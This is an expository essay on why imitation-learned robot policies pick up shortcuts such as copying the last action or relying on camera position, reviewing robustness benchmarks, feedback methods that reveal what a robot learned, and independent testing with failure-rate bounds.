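A common form of causal confusion is copying the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver waiting at a red light. In a 300-frame recording, a policy that always repeats the last action would match the driver in 299 frames, missing only the one when the light turns green, but it would never pull away. Wen and colleagues expect the problem wherever the teacher's actions change slowly and the robot's recent observations reveal the last one. In six simulated control tasks, they found that each learned policy's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions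 than the expert's was. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

In a normal run, this looks like a robot that freezes or keeps going too long. The operator will notice but may well blame the motors or the network connection. Cowling's arm, which had learned its operator's pause, also sat still. A robot that copies its last action looks fine on a stretch of track where the right action hardly changes.

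Corrections can bring the problem back. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, left a large policy unchanged and trained a small module to add a correction to each of its actions. The module learned from an operator's takeovers, and its target was the operator's action minus the policy's:

correction = a(operator) − a(policy).

If the module sees the policy's action, it can produce the second term by copying that action with the sign flipped, which leaves it to learn a(operator), the whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction this way has the same solutions as learning the whole action. The small module then has to relearn the task from a handful of takeovers, and it cancels out the large policy it was supposed to improve.

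The proof allows the module to be any function, so it does not show how badly a real network would do. Guo and colleagues tested that in a simulated task of sticking a soft pad onto a target. The original policy succeeded in 57.5 percent of runs. Adding a module that did not see the policy's action raised success to 95 percent, while adding one that saw the action lowered it to 40 percent. In many of the failed runs, the gripper hovered over the target making small adjustments until time ran out. An operator would probably think the robot needed more practice and give it more corrections.

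### Shortcuts from the camera, the background and the layout

When a robot freezes or hovers, operators can see that something is wrong. The greater risk is that a robot relies on cues that work perfectly where it was taught, such as the camera's position, what is on the wall behind the bench, or the corner of the table where the box always sits. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced shortcut learning on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of the foundation model π0.5, on two sets of demonstrations. The first set showed the robot following one instruction, recorded by a camera in position A. The second showed it following a different instruction, recorded by a camera in position B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in position A, the robot tended to carry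 out the first. It succeeded in only 20 percent of runs when the camera positions and instructions were swapped.

The person who taught that robot would have seen nothing wrong in a normal run. The camera would be in its usual position for that job, the operator would give the usual instruction, and the robot would carry it out. The robot would seem to understand the instruction even though it was relying on the camera view.

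Xing and colleagues also work out how strong such a link must be. They measure it by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two things are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. For two equally large sets of demonstrations with no tasks or camera positions in common, the link between task and camera position is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of tasks and camera positions within the two sets, in bits. With one task and one camera position in each set, C is 0 and the link is 1. With two equally common tasks and two equally common camera positions in each, varied independently, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. The sets need something in common to weaken it further. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, success with the original pairings swapped rose from 20 to 75 percent.

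More variety can also hurt performance. In simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success with unfamiliar pairings of task and position dropped to zero. A grower who moves the camera before teaching each new job makes the same mistake, and could easily mistake it for thoroughness.

A fixed object layout can also hide what a robot learned. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that a simulated robot had learned to put in a basket. The robot reached for the place where the bottle had been and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When the bottle is in its usual place, the same movement makes it look as if the robot has found the salad dressing.

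### How current policies do when conditions change

Most developers of robot foundation models report scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a single arm. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. High scores on LIBERO, like the soldier's ten crossings, can therefore hide what a robot learned.

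Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things about the tasks, one at a time, and tested ten policies. Three of them had almost the same score to begin with:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | New lighting | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% |
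| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% |

The first column of the table does not predict the rest. The policies also seemed to cope well with reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues found that on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the normal one. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the robot still tended to go for the soup.

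Those policies were from 2025, but in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer ones. They fine-tuned several versions of π0.5 on the same LIBERO demonstrations, varying whether and how the policy also had to predict what its camera would see next. Two versions scored 92.2 and 92.6 percent on the standard tasks, but 42.8 and 54.5 percent when the objects were moved. This experiment closely resembles the soldier's problem, because the two versions learned from the same demonstrations and did about equally well in familiar conditions, but behaved differently elsewhere.

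Kim and colleagues also tested five versions on a real arm, after fine-tuning each on the same 398 demonstrations. Each version made three attempts at each of 28 setups, for a total of 420 runs, and the person running the tests did not know which version was in control. The plain version, with no prediction task, succeeded in 71 percent of runs in familiar conditions, 53 percent with the main camera's picture blurred and 39 percent with a cooking pot in new places. The best version succeeded in 95, 80 and 64 percent. Another version succeeded more often than the plain one in familiar conditions (86 percent) but less often with the pot in new places (33 percent).

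There were only seven familiar setups, so the last reversal could be chance. The pot results also overstate the effect of a new layout, because the robot had to lift the lid by a small shiny knob, while the familiar runs used bowls. The comparison with blur is cleaner, and in it the plain version lost 18 points even though its wrist camera still worked perfectly.

Larger drops appear on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Each task has a clean version and a randomized one, with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), in *GreenWAM*, trained their policy on 50 clean demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 87.0 percent of clean runs and 48.1 percent of randomized ones. They also collected results for other policies, some of which had learned from clean demonstrations alone and some from those plus 500 randomized ones per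 task:

| Policy | Clean demonstrations only: clean / randomized scenes | Randomized demonstrations added: clean / randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 77.8% / 1.9% | 91.9% / 91.8% |
| π0.5 | 70.7% / 46.0% | 82.7% / 76.8% |
| X-VLA | 68.0% / 20.9% | 72.8% / 72.8% |

The figures come from several teams, and the second group had demonstrations that were more varied and eleven times as numerous. Still, 1.9 percent is strikingly low for Fast-WAM, which succeeds more than three times in four on a clean table. The right-hand column is encouraging because it suggests that the demonstrations cause the failures, rather than a limit of the policy. But an operator is unlikely to give 500 extra demonstrations of every task.

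The wording of an instruction can affect a robot's success as much as the scenery does. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) put three policies through 864 simulated runs, giving each the same goals in different words from identical starting positions. The policies reached the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often when the instruction described the moved object's position relative to the other object than when it described the other object's position relative to the moved one. For example, they succeeded in 20 of 24 runs when asked to move a mustard bottle so that it was to the right of a raisin box, but in 2 of 24 when asked to move the bottle so that the box was to its left.

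Few people would phrase an instruction in that second form, so the effect on everyday instructions is probably smaller. A more practical worry is that some runs counted as successes did not really succeed. One robot got a cube "behind the bowl" by moving the bowl, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success. Of the 167 runs that reached the requested arrangement, excluding those where the goal was already met at the start, 73 had lost it by the end. An operator who looked at the right moment would have counted those as successes too.

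### Does large-scale pretraining solve the problem?

A natural objection is that policies have these faults because they have too little experience. A foundation model that has already worked with thousands of cameras and tables should treat the operator's camera position as incidental, even after a few unrepresentative demonstrations.

Zhou and colleagues found that when they moved the objects in one group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of runs, while π0 and the older OpenVLA always failed. They attribute π0.5's greater tolerance to its larger network and more varied training data. By June 2026, π0.5 had reached 84.6 percent across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 percent for a newer policy. When the arm started in a new pose, the newer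 policy scored 96.2 percent, compared with 6.6 percent earlier for π0.

General-purpose models may do better still. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning, on the LIBERO-Plus tasks where π0.5 did worst. On one of these, putting a mug in a microwave, the model succeeded in 94.8 percent of runs. After an operator took over a few times and the system added those takeovers to its prompt, success rose to 99.6 percent.

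Results on real robots have also been fairly good. Sidorov and colleagues adapted their pretrained policy to a humanoid that packs a bottle and a cap into a bag. It completed 43 of 45 instructions in familiar conditions and 21 of 25 with objects or scenes it had not trained on. π0.5 completed 38 of 45 and 19 of 25, respectively.

So pretraining clearly helps, but the improvement is uneven. The policy in *ΔWAM* scored only 60.9 percent with the camera moved and 58.4 percent with the objects rearranged. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent policy fell from 96.8 percent on LIBERO to 80.0 percent on LIBERO-Plus, and did worst with new arm poses and camera positions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that a third policy ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus overall but succeeded in only 9.8 percent of runs when the camera moved.

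These comparisons also don't separate the effect of pretraining from other differences between policies. For a more controlled comparison, Sidorov and colleagues took a model that already had broad pretraining, trained a copy of it further on data from 20 families of robots, and then adapted both to RoboTwin in the same way. The extra robot data raised success by 7.9 points in clean scenes and by 5.4 points on average over clean and randomized scenes, which implies a gain of only about 2.9 points in randomized scenes. The policy improved most in clean scenes, where it was already good, but an operator would want the larger gain in randomized ones.

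Pretraining data can also contain shortcuts. Xing and colleagues tested three policies pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three picked up a Coke instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's recordings and the Coke task from another's, and the policies had apparently learned to choose a task by how the scene looked. The π0 that followed the camera position also had extensive pretraining, but two narrow sets of demonstrations were enough to mislead it.

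Pretraining changes the soldier's starting odds. Suppose the robot's earlier training included many muddy fords and plenty of gravel beside deep water, so that the odds favor the shallow rule by 9 to 1. Ten crossings at shallow places with gravel leave the odds unchanged. One success at a mud bank raises the probability of the shallow rule from 90 to about 99 percent, and one failure lowers it to 33 percent. But the soldier cannot learn from the ten crossings whether the odds started at 9 to 1.

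Even the supplier might not learn that from runs in clean scenes. When Sidorov and colleagues kept some video-prediction exercises in the last stage of training, success rose by 8.0 points in randomized scenes but did not change significantly in clean ones.

### Are the remaining failures harder to foresee?

A more capable robot fails less often, but its operator may find it harder to predict where it will fail. If a robot fails whenever someone moves the camera, people soon learn not to move the camera. But people may see a robot handle new lighting and clutter and assume that it can handle new scenes in general. When Sidorov and colleagues varied one thing at a time, extra objects on the table and changes of lighting each reduced their policy's performance by less than a point, while raising or lowering the table by 3 centimeters reduced it by 8 points. Many people would probably have expected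 table height to matter less than clutter or lighting.

An operator whose robot rarely fails has few failures to study, and those failures may not show what would go wrong in a different scene. Sidorov and colleagues' policy predicts video of what will happen next, so they could compare the prediction with the actual run. They reviewed 20 failures in clean scenes and 20 in randomized ones. In 19 of the clean failures, the predicted video matched what happened, including the mistake, such as a block that the gripper never released. In 13 of the randomized failures, the policy had misread the changed scene or gone for the wrong object. An operator who had studied only the clean failures would have been looking at a different problem from the one behind most of the randomized failures.

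On the other hand, the weak spots have been fairly consistent. New camera positions and arm poses caused the biggest drops in performance for Fei and colleagues in 2025 and again in *RoboSeed* a year later. An operator told to watch for those two changes could anticipate many failures without any insight into the particular robot. But a general list like that wouldn't include the soldier's gravel, which is specific to the streams near one camp.

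None of these experiments measured whether a policy's failures become harder for its teacher to predict as the policy succeeds in more conditions. They scored the policies, but no teacher had to predict where a policy would fail. A direct test would train a weaker and a stronger policy on the same operator's demonstrations, have the operator predict how each would do in a list of new conditions, and then run both.

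## The case that the robot should show its teacher what it has learned

At a shallow crossing with a gravel bank, the soldier sees the same clean run whichever rule the robot has learned. The soldier may lack information rather than good judgment. If so, the robot should supply that information, since it can often compute things its teacher never sees, such as what it would do next, how sure it is and which situations it treats as risky.

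Human students constantly give their teachers signs of what they have understood, such as frowning, nodding or looking at the wrong page. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, point out that a robot learning from demonstrations gives few such signs, because the person does the task and the robot only watches.

Researchers have tried several ways of showing people what a robot has learned. Some measured whether the robot learned more, some whether people got better at predicting its behavior, and a few whether people could find a fault in it. An operator deciding whether to use a robot needs to find its faults, and good results on the other two measures do not guarantee that the operator can.

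### Gaze feedback

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, people taught a learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects from the inner of two rings belonged in the closest bin, and objects from the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. When the teacher picked an object, the learner moved toward the bin it predicted. The object then went to the correct bin, and the learner updated its probabilities.

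The learner's guess combines all the sorting rules that it considers possible:

P(bin) = sum over rules of P(bin | rule) × P(rule).

The learner moves toward the bin with the highest probability, and the higher the probability, the faster it moves. Suppose it gives "closest bin" a probability of 70 percent and "same shape" 30 percent. If the teacher picks an outer-ring object for which the two rules pick out different bins, the learner heads for the closest bin at 70 percent of full speed. The teacher sees that the guess is wrong and knows to show the learner more outer-ring objects.

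Huang and colleagues tested this online with 87 people, who taught a virtual learner first without feedback and then with it. Each person had one of three kinds of learner:

| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of it |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | None | More accurate for both rules |
| Strong initial preference for the closest bin | Learned more | No significant change |
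| Unable to compare shapes | Learned less | More accurate for the shape rule |

The learner most like the soldier's robot could not compare shapes, so no number of examples could teach it the shape rule. With feedback, its teachers gave more examples, and Huang and colleagues think they kept trying until they realized the rule was impossible to teach. A soldier whose robot cannot sense depth would also benefit from finding out that more teaching won't help. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the gains, although everyone had completed a practice task beforehand.

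A second experiment used a real robot, which turned its head toward the bin it predicted for each object. Huang and colleagues did not tell the 17 participants what the gaze meant. The nine who worked it out chose better examples, taught their robot more, and judged more accurately how well it knew the inner-ring rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding, and the gaze did not measurably help them. Almost nobody noticed that the head turned faster when the robot was more confident. These groups are too small to settle much. An army could tell its soldiers what the gaze means rather than leave them to work it out.

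These experiments measured teaching and the teacher's estimate of the robot, not whether anyone could find a hidden fault. Gaze could help with that, because each demonstration would also test what the robot has learned. If the soldier steers toward a shallow crossing with mud banks and the robot's cameras turn to the gravel beside the deep pool, the soldier learns about the gravel rule before the robot enters the water. At a shallow crossing with gravel banks, though, the gravel rule turns the cameras to the correct place, so their movement doesn't reveal the fault.

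### Feedback on what the teacher meant

A robot can also learn something its teacher did not mean to teach from a demonstration. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to catch this by asking teachers what they meant. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle like sudoku. The robot had to fill a three-by-three grid with tokens so that no color, shape or size was repeated in any row or column, but it began without the concepts it needed, such as "unique colors" or "blue."

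In each of up to 25 turns, the teacher placed three tokens and wrote, in ten words or fewer, what they were trying to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens. A language model matched the teacher's words to a list of concepts, and a separate program calculated a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned in that turn).

If the robot learned nothing, the score was 1. The feedback used the average score over all turns so far.

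For example, a teacher places a small blue circle, a medium red circle and a small yellow triangle, and writes, "I want to show the robot unique colors." Color is the only feature that differs across all three tokens, so the robot learns only "unique colors." The mismatch is 1 − 1/1 = 0, and the feedback is positive. Another teacher wants to teach "large" but places three small tokens. The robot learns "small," and the mismatch is 1 − 0/1 = 1.

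The formula doesn't always detect when the robot has failed to learn a rule. Suppose a teacher wants to teach the robot that three tokens should differ in both color and shape, but two of the tokens are circles, so the robot learns only the color rule. The formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, which means a perfect match. Richter and colleagues report a score of 0.5 for this case, so their software may have calculated it differently.

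The researchers divided participants into three groups of 50. Those who got feedback based on their intentions averaged 80.9 percent of the maximum teaching score. Those who learned only whether the robot had picked up anything averaged 73.4 percent, and those with no feedback from the program averaged 68.3 percent. The advantage of intention-based feedback over the simpler kind barely passes a one-sided significance test and would fail a two-sided one.

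Richter and colleagues conclude that their feedback also gave teachers a better understanding of how the robot learned, but the teachers did not think so. They rated on a five-point scale whether they had a correct mental model of the robot's learning. The three groups averaged 2.06, 2.24 and 2.28, and the group with the most successful robots gave the lowest rating. People can evidently teach better without feeling that they understand the learner better. One likely reason is that the simpler feedback also rewarded cases where the robot learned something the teacher hadn't intended.

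This study measured teaching, but a similar score could in principle expose the gravel rule. If the soldier meant to teach "shallow" and the robot learned both "shallow" and "gravel," the mismatch would be 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. However, the puzzle robot had a list of concepts, each marked as learned or not, and a neural network has no such list. Somebody would first have to discover that the network had learned about gravel.

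### Examples that teach people the policy

Another approach reverses the roles and has the robot choose demonstrations that teach people how it behaves. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people work out a robot's reward function from its behavior, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Take a delivery robot that dislikes mud. If it takes a two-step detour around a patch, driving through mud must cost it at least as much as two steps. If it later drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour, mud must cost at most four steps. These two demonstrations narrow the cost down to

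2 ≤ cost of mud ≤ 4,

and an observer can then predict many of the robot's other choices.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 162 people, who watched demonstrations and predicted the robot's best path in new places. They predicted 89 percent of easy paths correctly, 68 percent of medium ones and 36 percent of hard ones. The demonstrations ranked most informative by a mathematical measure did not help people more. People who saw them got 61 percent of predictions right, compared with 67 percent for people who saw those ranked least informative. That difference could be chance, but people also rated the demonstrations with the highest mathematical ranking as the least informative. Presentation mattered more on the hard tests. When the researchers removed irrelevant mud and changed little between one demonstration and the next, people got 45 percent right, compared with 31 percent when the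 scenes were cluttered and dissimilar.

In a follow-up, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) chose demonstrations that would surprise the observer. Someone who has seen the robot avoid mud may expect it to take any detour, so the next demonstration should show it driving through the mud. Among 216 people, the surprising demonstrations raised accuracy on hard tests from 37 to 44 percent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 percent.

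Both studies measured prediction, and even with the better methods, people got more than half of the hard tests wrong. Participants also knew which features affected the robot's choices and only had to work out how much each one counted, whereas the soldier doesn't know that gravel is one of the features.

Mathematics teachers sometimes have students find the error in a wrong solution. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested this method for teaching people how a robot behaves. One group predicted a robot's path, a second also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths came from common mistakes in an earlier study. Of 39 participants, 30 came back a day or so later for a second test.

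The type of exercise had no significant effect on how well people predicted the robot's behavior in either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the other group got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember, but with only 8 to 12 people left in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The idea still suits the soldier's problem, because a picture of the robot entering deep water beside gravel would lead the soldier to ask the right question, although somebody would have to think of that mistake before drawing it.

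### Critical states

An operator does not need to know what a robot would do everywhere, since in most places one action is about as good as another. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, suggest showing people only critical states, the situations where the choice of action matters a great deal. They find them using the robot's own estimate of the value of each action, meaning the total reward it expects if it takes that action now and acts well afterward. A state is critical if

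highest value − average value > a chosen threshold.

Suppose a robot at the edge of a deep pool values turning back at 10, following the bank at 8 and driving in at −60. The average is −14, so the gap between the best option and the average is 24. On open ground, it might value its three options at 10, 9 and 8, a gap of only 1. With a threshold of 5, the operator would see the pool but not the open ground.

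In the first of two experiments, 72 people judged policies for the video game *Pong*. Huang and colleagues planted an error in some of the sets of critical states. People who saw a policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it significantly less and were less willing to use it. Trust did not fall significantly when the set only left out an important situation.

The second experiment used two simulated driving policies that crashed almost equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640. The worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw critical states, random states or a minute of driving for each policy, and indicated where they would take control. Only those who saw critical states chose to take over significantly more often from the worse policy. This comes close to detecting a fault, since they distinguished two policies with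 similar crash rates. The experiment did not test whether they could identify what was wrong with the worse one.

For the soldier, critical states have two weaknesses. First, they depend on the values the robot assigns to its actions. A robot that has learned to favor gravel might rate driving into deep water beside the gravel at 10 and the alternatives at 9 and 8. The gap is then only 1, so the most dangerous place on the stream does not count as critical. Second, the method selects only from places the robot has already visited. Huang and colleagues collected 10,000 steps of driving for each policy, grouped the most critical tenth into ten clusters and showed one state from each. If the soldier's robot has driven only near camp, all ten pictures will come from near camp.

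### Can explanations expose a planted fault?

The best evidence that people can find a hidden fault when given the right information comes from another video game. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test in which 60 people who were not experts in machine learning watched two programs play *Space Invaders*. The programs had almost the same average score, but one could not see its own ship. The participants had to identify the faulty program and choose from four options what it could not see.

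They then looked at 20 moments from the games. For each one, they saw the original picture and a similar picture in which the program would have acted differently. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second picture by changing the first as little as possible. The others saw the closest match from 25 million frames of recorded play. The percentages identifying the right program were:

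| Source of the second picture | After the videos | After the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a network | 57% | 90% |
| Closest recorded frame | 63% | 47% |

Nobody in the first group could name the specific fault after the videos, but 60 percent could after the generated pictures. The recorded frames, though real, seem to have confused people, probably because so much else had changed in them. The drop from 63 to 47 percent could be chance.

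The same technique might work well for showing that the robot relies on gravel. A soldier who saw two pictures of the same shallow crossing, and learned that the robot would cross only in the one with gravel, would understand the problem at once. But the people in the study knew that one program was faulty and had a short list of possible faults. The soldier has neither advantage, and has no sound robot to compare with this one.

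Other explanations have helped less. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts which earlier action had led to a program's failure, and showed one group what the program could have done instead. Seeing the alternative made no significant difference to how well people identified and corrected failures. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) showed 124 people heat maps of what a game-playing program focused on, bars for the kinds of reward it expected, both or neither. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither.

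A fault like the soldier's appears only in certain conditions, which makes it harder to find than blindness to a ship. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a similar task, in which participants have to find what triggers a change in a simulated car's behavior, much as the soldier would have to find the gravel. The car drives normally until the trigger occurs, such as being in a particular lane above another car, and then switches to a different policy. In one version, it starts trying to hit other cars. The participants all had some basic knowledge of computer science and AI, which many operators lack.

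### How people read success rates

Pictures and demonstrations take time to study, and a busy operator might prefer a number such as a success rate. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates and Beyond*, studied how non-roboticists use such numbers. They recruited 112 people online and kept data from 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door, and saw different combinations of four kinds of information: an estimated success rate, an estimated failure, the success rate from a similar task, and a typical failure from a similar task. Participants then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

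Sheidlower and colleagues took the estimates from published tests of the same tasks and presented them as the robot's own. The study therefore shows how people use accurate estimates, but it doesn't show whether robots can make them.

People were more comfortable with the robot when its success rate was higher. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, but 63 percent found the estimated descriptions useful, and 71 percent found those from similar tasks useful. That seems sensible, since someone who knows that the robot may grab the wrong bottle can watch for it. The soldier would know to be careful from a success rate of 75 percent, but would need a description such as "may enter deep water beside gravel" to know where.

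Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and even with it they were right only 61.9 percent of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66 percent of runs on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. Still, a success rate gives little information about how a single run will go. People may also infer too much from it, since the robot's average success rate was only about 76 percent when they were most confident that it would succeed.

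Many participants wanted to know how similar the related task was. One said they would "disregard the information and just use my gut" if it was not similar enough. The soldier likewise needs to ask how similar the next stream is to the ones near camp, where the robot's success rate was measured, but would have to know about the gravel to see that the next stream was different.

### Robots that judge when they have had enough demonstrations

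Measuring a robot's success rate accurately usually takes many test runs, which a soldier has no time for. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) instead have the robot calculate from the demonstrations whether it has received enough of them, so the teacher doesn't have to guess.

The robot considers many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations and gives each a probability. For each one, it calculates how far its present policy falls short of the best possible:

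regret = (value of best policy − value of robot's policy) / (value of best policy − value of random policy).

A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. The robot then finds a level of regret that it is 95 percent likely not to exceed, with some allowance for having checked only a sample of reward functions. If this level is below a limit the teacher has set, the robot reports that it has had enough demonstrations.

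This method can do something that watching clean runs cannot. Suppose that the soldier's robot has learned the gravel rule but considers the shallow rule equally likely. It would succeed at 30 of the 40 streams in the area, while a random policy would succeed at 8. If gravel is what matters, its regret is 0. If shallow water is what matters, its regret is

(1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.31.

The regret has a 50 percent chance of being 0.31, so a robot with a regret limit of 0.3 would ask for another demonstration. A demonstration at a mud bank could resolve the uncertainty.

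In simulated grid and driving tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that the robot was nearly always right about whether it had seen enough demonstrations. In a study with the limit set at 0.3, 11 people taught a robot in similar tasks. The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22 to 25 percent of the possible situations, compared with 45 to 69 percent for two simpler stopping rules. People rated the resulting policies 4.2 to 4.3 out of 5, not significantly higher than with the other rules. The study measured how efficiently people taught and how satisfied they were, but not whether they could predict the robot's behavior or find faults in it, which the method aims to make unnecessary.

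### When the robot's estimate shares its mistake

The calculation worked for the soldier because the robot had considered both rules. This requires the robot to use the same features as its teacher, which Trinh and colleagues call a strong but common assumption.

If the robot cannot sense depth, it does not consider the rule "cross where it is shallow." A rule based on gravel, which it can sense, fits all five crossings. The robot therefore calculates a regret of 0, although its true regret is 0.31, and reports that it has had enough demonstrations. More crossings beside gravel would only increase its confidence in the gravel rule.

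The same thing can happen even if the robot senses depth well. The regret is an average over the places the robot expects to work in. If its model of the area contains only streams like those near camp, both rules succeed everywhere in the model, so the regret is 0 under either. Earlier training could also have left the robot 96 percent sure of the gravel rule. The remaining 4 percent falls outside the 95 percent the calculation covers, so the robot again reports that it is ready.

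An estimate of the robot's readiness is useful to the extent that it would come out differently if the robot were wrong. If the robot would report that it is ready equally often with either rule, its report helps the soldier identify the rule no more than a clean crossing beside gravel does. Suppose instead that the estimate comes from a separate system with its own depth sensor, which would approve a robot with the shallow rule 95 percent of the time but one with the gravel rule only 20 percent of the time. Approval then multiplies the odds of the shallow rule by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 and raises its probability from 50 to about 83 percent.

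The confidence figure in the Army's river-crossing plan would have to meet that standard, and the soldier would have no way to check it. A prediction about a particular place is easier to check, because the soldier can compare it with what they know about streams. In simulations for the gaze study, Huang and colleagues gave an ideal teacher a list of features that the learner might lack, and the teacher could use the learner's wrong guesses alone to narrow down which one was missing. A soldier would have to come up with the list. But if the robot's cameras turn toward deep water at a ford with mud banks, a soldier who has gone to that ford can see that something is wrong, even without knowing why.

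## The case that approval should rest on independent tests

The robot's cameras would reveal the gravel rule only if the soldier chose a suitable stream. Supporters of independent testing think a teacher's opinion is the wrong basis for approving a robot, however well the teacher knows the job. They argue that someone other than the teacher should choose the conditions, run the robot in them and count the failures, and that this count should decide whether the robot goes into use.

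The argument for independent tests is based more on teachers' blind spots than on their skill. A teacher who never thought of mud banks while giving demonstrations will probably not think of them while testing either. Testers can also count failures without knowing what the policy learned. If the robot drives into deep water, the run is a failure whether gravel, shade or the color of the bank misled it.

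### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean series that long would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 25 seconds a run (picking a plant) | Time at 10 minutes a run (crossing a stream and coming back) |
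|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 4 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | 25 minutes | 10 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 2 hours | 50 hours |

A robot that fails one crossing in four could therefore still make ten clean crossings. A robot with the gravel rule would fail at that rate if it visited all 40 streams in the soldier's area equally often.

Fifty hours is more than six working days, and it is enough only if the robot never fails. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to give the same 1 percent bound. Even a robot that fails on average once in a thousand runs has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 runs.

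### Which runs count

The calculation treats the test runs as a random sample of the work ahead. If the soldier makes 299 clean crossings near camp, the bound of 1 percent holds for streams like those near camp, but it does not cover a stream with gravel beside deep water. Testing ten different streams drawn at random from the 40 would be far better, because the draw would have only about a 3.5 percent chance of missing all ten of the bad ones. The tester would not have to suspect gravel, and would need only a list of the streams and a way to choose from it at random.

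Random draws often miss rare dangers, though. If only one of the 40 streams were bad, a draw of ten would miss it three times in four. A tester can include rare conditions on purpose, but each one needs its own runs. Two kinds of bank, two loads and two water levels make eight combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 5 percent in each would take 8 × 59 = 472 runs without a failure, or about 79 hours.

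The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the runs. Retraining the robot after a correction gives it a different policy, so strictly speaking the count of runs starts again from zero.

### Moving the runs into a learned simulator

Researchers have tried to spend less time testing on real robots by using learned simulators. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of robots, so nobody has to build a model of the workplace by hand. It takes the current camera image and the policy's next action and generates the image that should come next. The policy responds to that image with another action, and this repeats until the run ends.

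In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated 4,186 simulated 30-second runs of eight policies, starting from the opening images of real test runs. A language model that can read images scored each run from 0 to 5. The policies' simulated scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on real robots. The evaluation took 100 hours of processor time, or about 12.5 hours and 520 runs per policy.

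A correlation that high means the simulator can rank policies from better to worse, but its failure rates could still be wrong. If three policies failed in 10, 20 and 40 percent of real runs and the simulator estimated 5, 10 and 20 percent, the correlation would be 1, even though every estimate would be half the true rate.

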